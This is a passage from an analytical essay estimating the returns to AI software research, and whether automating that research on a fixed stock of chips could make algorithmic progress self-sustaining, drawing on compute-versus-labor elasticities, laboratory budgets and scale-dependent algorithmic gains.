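The first two efficiency rates are Gundlach and colleagues' estimates for pretraining, at small scale and at the scale of the largest models. The other three come from Ho and colleagues, Whitfill and colleagues, and Ho's 2026 essay. The first two headcount columns span the range of recent growth at the leading laboratories, and the last is close to OpenAI's growth between 2016 and late 2023.

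The most sensible combinations take both rates from similar periods, which the calibration does not do. These combinations give an *r* well above 1. Pairing the threefold rate with OpenAI's slower growth before the hiring boom gives 2.7, although one company represents the whole field poorly. Pairing Ho's tenfold rate with the recent doubling or tripling of staff gives between 2.1 and 3.3.

That is only weak evidence for high returns, because Ho's 80% interval for efficiency growth runs from twofold to 50-fold a year. If headcount triples, those limits correspond to *r* values of 0.63 and 3.6.

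Every entry in the grid also assumes balanced growth, and the chess data show that this assumption can cause a large error. If language models were as far above their balanced path as Stockfish was, correcting for it would reduce an apparent *r* of 2.7 to about 0.9. The recent surge in hiring could bias the ratio in the opposite direction. Measuring either effect would require fitting the law to a detailed history of efficiency and research effort at the laboratories that build language models. Those laboratories have not published such a history, though Stockfish's developers have published one for their program.

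## How much of the progress came from experimental compute?

AI laboratories were buying computers while they were hiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. At the pace of its recent hiring, its staff would have grown a little over fourfold over the same period. Many of the chips served customers, but many also ran experiments, and researchers with more chips can test ideas that they previously lacked the computing power to try.

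Dividing efficiency growth by headcount growth attributes to researchers all the progress that extra chips made possible. If staff and chips always grew together, the ratio would still predict the effect of adding both, but in the thought experiment about automated research, labor grows while the stock of chips stays fixed. Tadepalli bases the estimate of 1.07 on staff alone and leaves to future research the case where experimental compute limits progress.

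The machine learning workforce and experimental compute both grew almost every year, so analysts can't separate their contributions using historical growth rates alone. The other information they have used comes mostly from laboratories' budgets.

### Two extremes

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt used rough figures for language models to bound the problem. He estimated that each year algorithms get three to four times better, hardware grows fourfold and labor grows 1.6-fold. For labor, he started from a yearly doubling of staff, adjusted for quality, and reduced it to 1.6 using the parallelization penalty from Davidson's 2023 model.

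If hardware produced all of the progress, extra researchers would add nothing, and automating research on a fixed stock of chips would not speed up progress. If labor produced all of it, a 1.6-fold increase in labor yielded a gain of about 3.5-fold, so the return to labor was ln 3.5 divided by ln 1.6, or 2.7. Because the 1.6 already includes the parallelization penalty, 2.7 is the return to making the same researchers faster. The return to hiring more of them would be ln 3.5 divided by ln 2, or 1.8. With compute fixed, the return to hiring could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 1.8.

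To narrow the range, Greenblatt guessed, based partly on some poll questions, that researchers with a tenth of their compute would work about 2.5 times slower once they had adapted. That implies an elasticity of 0.4 for compute, since 10 to the power of 0.4 is 2.5, and Greenblatt gave labor the remaining 0.6. With these weights, research effort grew by 0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6, or 0.84 a year. Dividing ln 3.5, or 1.25, by 0.84 gives a return of 1.5 when both inputs grow. When only labor grows, the return is 0.6 × 1.5, or 0.9.

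The figure falls from 0.9 to 0.7 if researchers would work three times slower rather than 2.5 times slower. Greenblatt's original calculation mistakenly divided yearly growth factors instead of their logarithms, and Greenblatt accepted a commenter's correction.

### Weighting inputs by what they cost

Cunningham and colleagues replace the guess about elasticities with spending data. With labor *L* and experimental compute *E* as the only inputs, their formula for the growth of research effort is

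$$g_I = S_L\, g_L + S_E\, g_E$$

where $S_L$ and $S_E$ are the shares of research spending that go to each input. (They also include the inference compute that AI systems use for research, which was probably small until recently.)

The correct weights are elasticities. If 1% more compute raises research effort by 0.7%, compute growth should have a weight of 0.7. Nobody can observe these elasticities directly, but they will equal a laboratory's spending shares if it gets as much research as it can for its money.

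Suppose a laboratory spends $70 million on compute and $30 million on staff, so 1% more compute costs $700,000 and 1% more staff costs $300,000. If either increase raised research effort by 0.5%, a dollar spent on staff would add more than twice as much research as a dollar spent on compute, and the laboratory should move money from compute to staff. It should stop when an extra dollar adds the same amount of research either way. The effects of a 1% increase in each are then proportional to their costs, so if the split is still 70 to 30, they are 0.7% for compute and 0.3% for staff.

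In symbols, let $X_i$ be the amount of input *i* and $p_i$ its price. Minimizing cost means that $p_i = \mu\,\partial I/\partial X_i$, with the same μ (mu) for every input, and therefore

$$S_i = \frac{p_i X_i}{\sum_j p_j X_j} = \frac{\partial I}{\partial X_i}\,\frac{X_i}{I}$$

The right-hand side is the elasticity. The last step assumes that doubling every input doubles research effort. This is harmless because research effort has no natural unit, and λ in the Jones law can account for any loss from working in parallel.

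Ho and Whitfill applied this correction to OpenAI for the years after it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. In log terms, spending on compute grew by about 1.3 a year, staff by 0.85 and algorithmic efficiency by 1.1. They gave compute a weight of two thirds.

With staff as the only input, the return is 1.1/0.85, or 1.29. With both inputs, effort grew by ⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85, or 1.15 a year, so the joint return is 1.1/1.15, or 0.96. If compute stays fixed, doubling the staff raises effort by a third of a doubling, so the return to labor is a third of 0.96, or 0.32. Doubling both staff and compute would therefore make algorithms 1.9 times as efficient, compared with about 1.25 times for doubling staff alone. Someone who ignored compute would have predicted that doubling staff would make them 2.4 times as efficient.

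The two-thirds weight has much more influence on the return to labor than on the joint return. The table repeats the calculation with other weights:

| Weight on compute | Joint return | Return to labor with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 0.40 | 1.07 | 0.64 |
| 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0 |

The joint return stays close to 1 because compute and staff grew at fairly similar rates, so any weighted average of those rates is similar too. Cunningham and colleagues assume that staff and experimental compute both triple every year, so the weights make no difference in their calibration. The weights would matter as soon as one input stopped growing.

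Ho and Whitfill also cut their paper-count estimates by two thirds. The estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and the top of its interval falls from 3.21 to 1.07.

### How laboratories divide their budgets

The two-thirds weight on compute is roughly midway between two estimates of its share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, so compute made up 59% of the total. Counting only research staff, adding their stock awards and using a broader definition of research spending raised that figure to about 75%.

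The answer depends heavily on which computing costs count as research. Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development at about $5 billion in 2024. That combines $3 billion that the company classed as training with an estimated $2 billion for research. The accounts showed $1 billion for research but spread the cost over several years, which Epoch AI assumed to be two. These figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the end of the year. With salaries at $700 million, $5 billion would give compute a weight of 88%, but that is too high because the salary figure leaves out share awards.

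Only about $500 million of OpenAI's $5 billion in research and development compute spending went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, and models that OpenAI never released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports a similar pattern at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their finances when they went public in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax, 12.3% at Z.ai and 9.6% at OpenAI. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of computation is probably somewhat smaller than their share of spending.

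The companies' filings also show what they paid their staff. Epoch AI has compiled these figures along with press reports about Anthropic:

| Company and period | R&D compute | Staff | Compute's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 75% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 72% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | at most $2.9 billion | at least 59% |

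The figures for Anthropic come from near-final projections, and its $2.9 billion includes other expenses as well as staff. For MiniMax and Z.ai, using Denain and Wu's percentages to remove final training runs lowers compute's share to about 70%. Removing salespeople and other staff who don't do research would raise it again. An earlier Epoch AI study, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. Two thirds therefore looks like a sensible estimate of compute's share of spending.

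An input's share of spending may not equal its elasticity. Laboratories may not be able to hire good researchers as fast as they would like, and they sign contracts for chips years ahead. One reader of Whitfill and Wu's work guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its output 1.5-fold, while doubling its chips would raise it only 1.18-fold. That would put compute's weight at about 0.3 and, using Ho and Whitfill's growth rates, the return to labor at about 0.8. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even when a firm chooses badly, its spending shows what it believes each input is worth. But the belief could be wrong, and stock awards make labor's share of spending depend on the company's valuation.

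The weights may be changing as well. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If compute spending triples while staff costs double, compute's share rises from 67% to 75% in a year. These totals include compute used to serve customers, which was about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, so compute's share of research spending may have changed less.

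### Can researchers replace chips?

Using fixed weights means assuming that researchers can always find useful work without more chips. With a weight of one third on labor, a thousandfold increase in labor raises research effort tenfold, and a millionfold increase raises it a hundredfold. But a large enough workforce might spend nearly all its time waiting for experiments to finish.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which a cost-minimizing firm raises its ratio of compute to labor when labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. It enters the formula for research effort as follows:

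$$I = \left(\alpha E^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\alpha)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here α sets the relative importance of compute. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and adding labor to a fixed stock of chips can raise research effort only up to a limit. The fixed-weight formula is the case where σ is 1.

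In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from the choices of four laboratories: OpenAI (2016–2024), DeepMind (2014–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024). For each year, they estimated staff numbers, wages, research compute and the rental price of compute. They measured how much compute per employee rose as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If the relative price of compute falls tenfold, a laboratory will use about three times as much compute per employee if its σ is 0.5, ten times as much if it is 1, and a hundred times as much if it is 2.

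In this data, the elasticity of substitution σ is estimated at 2.58, which makes researchers and compute strong substitutes. Laboratories responded to cheap compute by using far more of it.

However, compute may also have surged because researchers needed larger experiments to learn anything useful about the largest models as those models grew. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a version in which the second input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest training run, measured as research compute divided by training compute. They estimated σ at −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of large experiments also rises.

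The gap between the versions survived most of their checks. Standard errors are in parentheses:

| Data or method | σ using raw compute | σ using frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| Only 2020 onward | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |
| Adjusted cost of compute | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

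Whitfill and Wu call the results similar in all cases, but the 0.89 in the last row is below 1, while the main estimate is above 1. The adjustment in that row accounts for better algorithms, which make an experiment cheaper even if the price of computation stays the same. With this adjustment, the price of compute fell much faster than rental prices did, so the same increase in compute use implies a weaker response to price. The 0.89 is only about one standard error below 1, so it is still compatible with the fixed-weight formula.

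Neither version is convincing. Whitfill and Wu note that if raw compute were the right input, controlling for training compute should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed enormously. The frontier version has a data problem, because nobody publishes yearly figures for research compute. Whitfill and Wu set it to a third of training compute for every company and year, so the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes in their data, and training compute appears on both sides of the equation. That alone makes the equation fit well, so its R² of 0.98 is little evidence that the model is right.

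The one-third figure is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development compute as on final runs. An error in the level would not bias σ if it were the same every year. But if laboratories gradually changed how much they experimented for each training run, that change would bias both versions.

### Evidence from factories

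Before any estimates existed for AI, Epoch AI researchers used one from manufacturing. In a 2014 study, Oberfield and Raval had estimated the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in American factories at 0.7. The Epoch researchers suggested that, at that value, an acceleration driven by software alone would fade before efficiency improved tenfold.

Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), gives several reasons why factory studies may be a poor guide to AI research. The ratio of labor to capital in those studies typically varies only about twofold, whereas automation could raise the ratio of research labor to compute by many orders of magnitude. Studies over longer periods find higher values of σ, perhaps because firms reorganize production around whichever input is plentiful. Factory studies also measure the effect of adding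 workers, while automated researchers could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Better judgment about which experiments to run would reduce the need for compute.

Davidson also calculates the ceilings that different values of σ imply. The middle column below gives compute and labor equal weight today, as Davidson does. The last column gives compute a weight of two thirds, as in Ho and Whitfill's example.

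| σ | Fastest possible progress, equal weights | Fastest possible progress, two thirds on compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2× today's pace | 1.5× |
| 0.67 | 4× | 2.3× |
| 0.71 | 6× | 2.8× |
| 0.83 | 32× | 7.6× |
| 0.87 | 102× | 15× |
| 0.91 | 1,024× | 58× |

Estimates of σ from the wider economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87. Davidson asked AI researchers what they could do with unlimited help, and finds a ceiling below ten times today's pace implausible. Researchers could, for example, design better experiments, stop failing ones early, and optimize every part of the software. A washing machine factory would gain much less from such changes. Davidson concludes that σ in AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

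That conclusion depends on the equal weights. With two thirds of the weight on compute, a σ of 0.83 gives a ceiling of only 7.6, so anyone who shares Davidson's intuition about speed would need a σ closer to 1. A skeptic can instead keep the lower σ and accept the low ceiling, which Davidson considers a viable position. The argument depends mostly on the intuition about unlimited help, which nobody has tested.

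Greenblatt objected to the formula itself. Since AlexNet, the compute available for experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude, and labor by perhaps three or four. If the two were strong complements, compute would now be so plentiful relative to labor that adding more would hardly help. Laboratories would also be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it became cheaper, but they are not. Davidson found this persuasive against the version of the formula that uses raw compute. The objection does not apply to the version that uses the number of frontier-sized experiments, because training runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so that number has risen by far less than eight orders of magnitude.

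### Counting experiments instead of chips

Ho and Whitfill's correction may be unnecessary if progress depends on the number of frontier-sized experiments. Suppose this number stayed constant while staff grew by 0.85 a year and efficiency by 1.1. The past growth rates would then already reflect what additional researchers achieve with a fixed number of experiments, and the return would be the labor-only ratio, 1.1/0.85 = 1.29.

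Davidson used similar reasoning when adjusting an estimate of *r* for the lack of growth in experimental compute. Davidson argued that growing compute had not increased the number of experiments near the frontier, and so lowered the estimate only from about 4 to about 3. Ho and Whitfill's method would have lowered it to 1.3.

But a constant number of experiments is hard to reconcile with a σ near zero. If researchers could achieve nothing without more large experiments, research effort would have stayed flat for a decade while ideas got harder to find, and progress should have slowed. Davidson goes further, arguing that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. Algorithmic progress has not obviously slowed over that time, although the measurements are too rough to rule out a modest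 slowdown.

Davidson is not confident that the decline holds for individual laboratories. A commenter replied that a company whose training runs become a hundred times as expensive can still spend half its training compute on 500 experiments, each using a thousandth of the total. The 2024 and 2025 budgets would easily allow this, since final training runs used about a tenth to a quarter of research and development compute.

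Better software also lets a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model to a given level, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments at that level. Ho and Whitfill's figure of 0.32 is for the case with no such benefit. If the compute needed per experiment fell as fast as the compute needed per unit of AI labor, doubling efficiency would double both inputs, and the relevant return would be the joint 0.96. If experiments gained only half as much in logarithmic terms, the return would be 0.64.

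It is uncertain how much the efficiency gains would help experiments. AI systems doing research would mostly use inference compute, while many experiments involve training, which may not become more efficient at the same pace. A laboratory that wants to learn about its newest and largest models also gains little from being able to run experiments on older ones with less compute. Davidson answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments, and that some improvements, such as better tools around a finished model, need few large experiments. Ho and Whitfill propose settling part of the question by giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets.

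### Hardware and software at a similar pace

Ege Erdil has suggested a way to estimate the returns to software research without counting researchers. In several fields, about half of the improvement seems to come from using more resources and half from using them better. In computer vision between 2012 and 2022, roughly 40% of the gains came from better algorithms and 60% from more compute and data. In chess, Stockfish 8 would have reached a rating of about 3,000 on a home computer from 1997, compared with about 2,500 for the programs of that time. On 2015 hardware it reached about 3,400. So better software added around 500 points and better hardware around 400.

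To explain the pattern, Erdil imagines a developer who divides a growing budget among several methods of improving performance, each of which follows the Jones law. The developer shifts money between methods until the last dollar spent on each brings the same gain. If everything grows steadily, spending on each method must grow at the same rate *g*, and method *i* improves at the rate $r_i g$, where $r_i$ is its returns. Two methods that improve equally fast must therefore have equal returns.

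Doubling cumulative spending on compute buys twice as many chips, so the returns to buying compute, *r*, are 1. If software has improved about as fast as compute has grown, its *r* should also be about 1. As a check, output in the American economy rises roughly with the capital stock to the power of 0.3, so capital has an *r* of about 0.3, and Bloom and colleagues' data give nearly the same value for productivity.

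For language models, the argument depends on how fast efficiency has grown, which is disputed. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a yearly tripling of efficiency implies an *r* of 0.73, and a tenfold gain implies 1.5. Falling chip prices complicate this, since the semiconductor industry pays for most of the research behind them. Erdil thinks the problem is small in machine learning, where compute has grown much faster than Moore's law alone would allow.

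In this model, money spent on software pays for both researchers and their experiments. The result is therefore comparable to Ho and Whitfill's joint return of 0.96, which it roughly supports, but it is not evidence about the 0.32 for labor alone. Erdil also concedes that there was no reason in advance to expect an even split, and that there are other possible explanations, such as hardware growth itself producing the software progress by letting researchers run experiments they could not run before. Hardware and software would then advance at a similar pace no matter how little the additional researchers contributed.

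## Would the same gains have appeared without larger training runs?

Growing compute can also inflate measured efficiency. Suppose a new design needs a third as much compute as the old one in small training runs, but only a hundredth as much in very large ones. A laboratory adopts the new design and then enlarges its training runs every year. Its models pull further ahead of what the old design could have done with the same compute, so measured efficiency keeps rising even though nobody has discovered anything since the first year.

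Algorithmic progress is scale-dependent when its gains are larger in large training runs than in small ones. If much of past progress was scale-dependent, the same researchers would have achieved less with a fixed stock of chips, and the usual estimates of *r* are too high for the thought experiment about automated research.

### Looking for a 22,000-fold gain

Ho and colleagues' trend implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues try to trace that gain to particular inventions. They ran ablation experiments on a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, replacing single components with older ones and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

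Most of the components had little effect. A newer activation function, the formula that each layer applies to its signals, improved efficiency 1.17-fold. A newer way of encoding word order improved it 1.44-fold, and newer learning rate schedules improved it by less than 5%. Of the changes made since the first transformers, moving the step that keeps a layer's numbers in a stable range produced the largest gain, 1.87-fold.

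Multiplying the separate gains from four such changes gives a 3.55-fold gain, but undoing all four at once removed only a 1.33-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that testing changes one at a time exaggerates their value, because an old component works worse in a modern design than it did alongside other components of its era.

Before transformers, the standard design for language was the LSTM, a network that reads text one piece at a time. Replacing an LSTM with the modern transformer improved efficiency 7.9-fold at this small scale. Even with other studies' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting up text, and mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each word) included, the total is below 100-fold, less than 1/200 of 22,000.

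The team then trained both designs at a range of sizes. In the first version of the paper, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in runs of about 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times as efficient in runs about thirty times larger. The modern transformer's advantage over a 2017-style one hardly changed with size.

A second scale-dependent gain came from changing how developers divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra compute on bigger models and relatively little on more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the two should grow in equal proportion, an approach now called Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that Chinchilla scaling was 3.7 times as efficient as the older approach in runs of about 10²² operations, and its advantage grows in larger runs. Later studies traced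 the original mistake partly to the small size of the models Kaplan's team had used.

If these results are extrapolated to training runs of about 10²² operations, the trend level for notable models in 2023, the total gain since 2012 is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The move from LSTMs to transformers contributes 352-fold and Chinchilla scaling 3.7-fold, which together make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

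### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The LSTM runs stopped short of 10¹⁷ operations, so extending the results to 10²² means extrapolating over more than five orders of magnitude. In the essay for Epoch AI, Ho finds the argument persuasive but calls an extrapolation of this length heroic. A small change in the slope makes a big difference at 10²². Between the first version of the paper and the current one, the transformer's advantage in the smallest runs rose from 6.3-fold to 7.9-fold, yet the total for 2023 fell from 6,930-fold to 3,360-fold.

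Results from 2017 allow a partial check of Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, the first version of which gave a 91-fold advantage for that year. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compared the first transformers with the best rival translation systems, in runs of very roughly 10¹⁹ operations, and put the advantage at 20- to 50-fold. The comparison is loose, since one of the rivals was a group of convolutional networks rather than an LSTM, but it suggests that the advantage grew with scale, though perhaps more slowly than the first version assumed. Nobody has checked the remaining three orders of magnitude, which would mean training an enormous LSTM.

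Such an LSTM might also do better than expected, because developers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and almost nobody has done the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues concede that better settings could shrink the gap or even change its slope. Earlier studies they cite disagree about whether a network's design affects the slope at all. One found that transformers gain more from scale than LSTMs in speech, while another found little difference between several designs in translation.

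Other evidence suggests that the small experiments missed some scale-dependent gains. Gundlach and colleagues credited mixture-of-experts designs with a constant twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that estimate larger gains, which grow with compute. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a 3.7-fold gain from newer recipes at 10¹⁹ operations, compared with the 1.33-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured for four post-2017 changes in much smaller runs. The two experiments tested different changes and used different scoring methods, so scale may explain only part of that gap.

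### Sorting innovations by their need for compute

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), one of Sanderson's coauthors, asked which kinds of innovation need large training runs. Josephson calls an innovation compute-independent if it helps at every scale, and compute-dependent if it helps only in large runs and does little or even harm in small ones. The team classified innovations based largely on the literature, partly by whether they appeared in models of all sizes or only in the largest. They then tested several on small versions of GPT-2, the main one with about 165 million parameters.

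Three compute-independent innovations together gave about a 3.5-fold gain. The compute-dependent innovations made the smallest models worse and had roughly no net effect as the models grew. Josephson contrasts the 3.5-fold gain with the 10- to 50-fold gains reported in the literature for innovations such as the transformer, and credits compute-dependent innovations with perhaps 99% of the cumulative improvement.

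The experiments are weaker evidence than the 99% figure suggests. They confirm that some innovations fail in small models, but the large gains come from published results. One of the three compute-independent innovations, FlashAttention, makes the same calculation run faster without reducing the number of operations, so the 3.5-fold gain is not purely a saving in compute. The value of *r* also depends on logarithmic growth, and the 99% is not a share of that. If compute-dependent innovations brought a 50-fold gain and compute-independent ones a 3.5-fold gain, the compute-dependent ones would account for about 76% of logarithmic growth.

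### Efficiency that grows without discoveries

When algorithms' benefits depend on scale, the measured growth rate depends on the baseline used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains mixture-of-experts transformers of an unchanging design, using more compute each year at the historical pace. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays constant relative to ordinary transformers, because the paper treats the advantage of mixture-of-experts over ordinary transformers as a constant factor of two. If the developer's staff doubled every year without discovering anything, *r* would be 0.7 with LSTMs as the baseline and zero with ordinary transformers.

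In practice, researchers discovered new algorithms while training runs grew. Cunningham and colleagues summarize Gundlach and colleagues' results as efficiency growth of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. In logarithms, the small-scale rate is 44% of the frontier rate, so using it would cut *r* by more than half regardless of headcount growth. Forethought gets a similar answer from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold up to 2025 for developers who kept enlarging their runs, but would have risen only 155-fold in runs held at 10¹⁸ operations, or half as much in logarithms. The paper's current version has a flatter slope, which would narrow the gap.

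If a laboratory's supply of chips stopped growing today, it would still be training at a very large scale, where it already has nearly all of the transformer's advantage. A forecaster therefore needs to know how much the next discoveries would add at that scale. Neither small-scale figure quite measures this, and a comparison with LSTMs can't show it.

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme model to show what could go wrong. The usual assumption is that capability *C* depends on effective compute, *A* × *T*, where *T* is training compute. They replace it with

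$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

where min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of the two. Better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them:

| Training compute *T* | Algorithms *A* | Capability *C* | Efficiency as usually measured, *C*/*T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

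From the first row to the second, researchers improve the algorithms tenfold and capability rises tenfold. From the second to the third, they improve the algorithms tenfold again, but capability doesn't change. In the last row, the algorithms stay the same, but training compute grows tenfold and so does measured efficiency.

An analyst who assumes that *C* = *A* × *T* calculates efficiency by dividing capability by training compute. In this model, the result is always the smaller of *A* and *T*. Once *A* exceeds *T*, measured efficiency grows exactly as fast as training compute, even if all research has stopped. Dividing that growth by the growth in headcount gives a positive *r*, but on fixed hardware the true return to more research would be zero.

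Nobody thinks reality is this extreme, so consider a milder case. Suppose measured efficiency triples each year while staff double, which gives an *r* of 1.6. If larger training runs produced half of the efficiency growth in logarithms, *r* on fixed hardware is only 0.8. This adjustment lowers the numerator, so it comes on top of any correction for experimental compute in the denominator. Halving efficiency growth in Ho and Whitfill's example would lower their return to labor from 0.32 to 0.16.

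Halving is probably too much for recent progress, though. Ho points out that models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale dependence. Some gains from data may even shrink with scale. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training text helped when compute was scarce, but not filtering worked best with enough compute. There is little evidence on whether scale matters for training on problems with checkable answers, the main source of recent gains. Forethought suspects that it does, since a model must sometimes succeed before training can reinforce its successes, but no one has measured how the gain changes with compute.

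### Would researchers have found other methods?

Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they had large runs to work with, a possibility Cunningham and colleagues raise themselves. Researchers had little reason to look for algorithms that needed far more compute than existed, and they couldn't have tested them. As compute grew, it made sense to look for methods that would exploit the growth. If compute were limited for a long time, researchers (or AI systems doing their work) might instead look for methods that get more out of runs of a fixed size. Economists call it directed technical change when the direction of research responds to which resources are plentiful or scarce.

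*Pretraining progress is mostly data* gives this view some support. It argues that new model designs were valuable mainly because they made it possible to use more compute. As models grew, training became unstable or ran out of memory, and much of the research went into fixing these problems. Those researchers were not trying to improve small runs, so the slow progress of small runs is weak evidence of what they could have achieved if they had tried.

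DeepSeek's experience fits this pattern less well. Export controls limited the Chinese company's access to advanced chips, and it trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million GPU-hours, compared with about 31 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better. The chip shortage apparently pushed its researchers toward efficiency. But Josephson notes that the most effective methods they used work best at large scale, and even 2.8 million GPU-hours is a very large run. A company with a large but fixed stock of chips could still use such methods, but it couldn't count on their advantage growing every year.

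Ho doubts that large gains at constant compute are waiting to be found, and asks why nobody has found them already. University researchers are a good test because they have long worked with small budgets and had good reason to look for such gains. But they also had much less money than the leading laboratories and may have worked on other questions, so their failure to find these gains is evidence against the optimistic view but does not refute it.

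Fixed hardware could also make discoveries harder to recognize. In the smallest runs, the transformer's advantage was less than tenfold, and a design with a smaller advantage might lose to a well-tuned older one at that scale. Davidson has argued that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading laboratories now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, enough to reveal many scale-dependent effects. However, a laboratory whose stock of chips stopped growing would still have those chips and could keep running such experiments.

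Forethought adds a reason the correction could go the other way. If each level of compute makes a new set of algorithms worth finding, the past rate of discovery is a poor guide to the rate at the next level. A laboratory that automated its research just after a large expansion might find many methods that nobody could test before. Nobody can tell from past data how many there would be, so this possibility widens the range of plausible returns without clearly raising its middle.

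### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers first need to establish how much recent progress depends on scale. Cunningham and colleagues ask for efficiency estimates at several scales, and *Pretraining progress is mostly data* proposes repeating its grid of recipes and data with larger runs. If methods from 2025 improve on those of 2023 by the same factor in small and large runs, recent estimates of *r* need little correction for larger training runs. The comparison should use a recent transformer as its baseline, because an LSTM baseline would mix gains from new discoveries with gains from the transformer, an older discovery whose advantage grows with scale.

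Even a perfect grid would not show whether researchers could change direction, because it contains only the methods they chose to develop. Studying people who deliberately work on small runs can help answer that question. Contributors to a public contest to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, put the cost of human labor at roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, according to a study that Cunningham and colleagues describe. If that price stayed constant, doubling the speed would take about 70 such steps and cost around $175,000, a tiny sum for a large laboratory. The price would surely rise as the easy improvements ran out, and a faster run does not always use fewer operations. But a long record of the cost of each further improvement would show how quickly returns diminish when compute is fixed and people are trying to economize on it.

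A pause in the growth of training runs would be even more informative. If past gains depended on scale, efficiency growth at the frontier should fall soon after the runs stop growing. It should then recover if researchers can turn to other methods, and stay low if they can't. Ho suggests studying what happens to software progress when researchers are short of compute. Such a study would have to run long enough for them to abandon old projects and start new ones, because efficiency growth should slow in the first few months either way.

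## What returns would make software progress self-sustaining?

In a toy model from Eth and Davidson, a fixed set of chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling requires 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If the later doublings require only 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up.

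Ideas get harder to find in both cases. But the research workforce doubles whenever efficiency doubles, so progress speeds up if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

The Jones law of motion gives the same result in general. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips *c*, research effort is proportional to efficiency, or *I* = *cA*. Epoch AI substitutes this into the law:

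$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta}(cA)^{\lambda} = \theta c^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Since θ and *c* are constants, the growth rate rises with *A* only when λ is larger than β, that is, when *r* = λ/β is above 1. If *r* is below 1, efficiency keeps growing, but ever more slowly. If *r* is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant. That would be a strange coincidence, though Eth and Davidson suggest that people might hold progress near a constant rate by tightening restrictions when AI improves too fast and relaxing them when it slows, much as governments did with COVID lockdowns.

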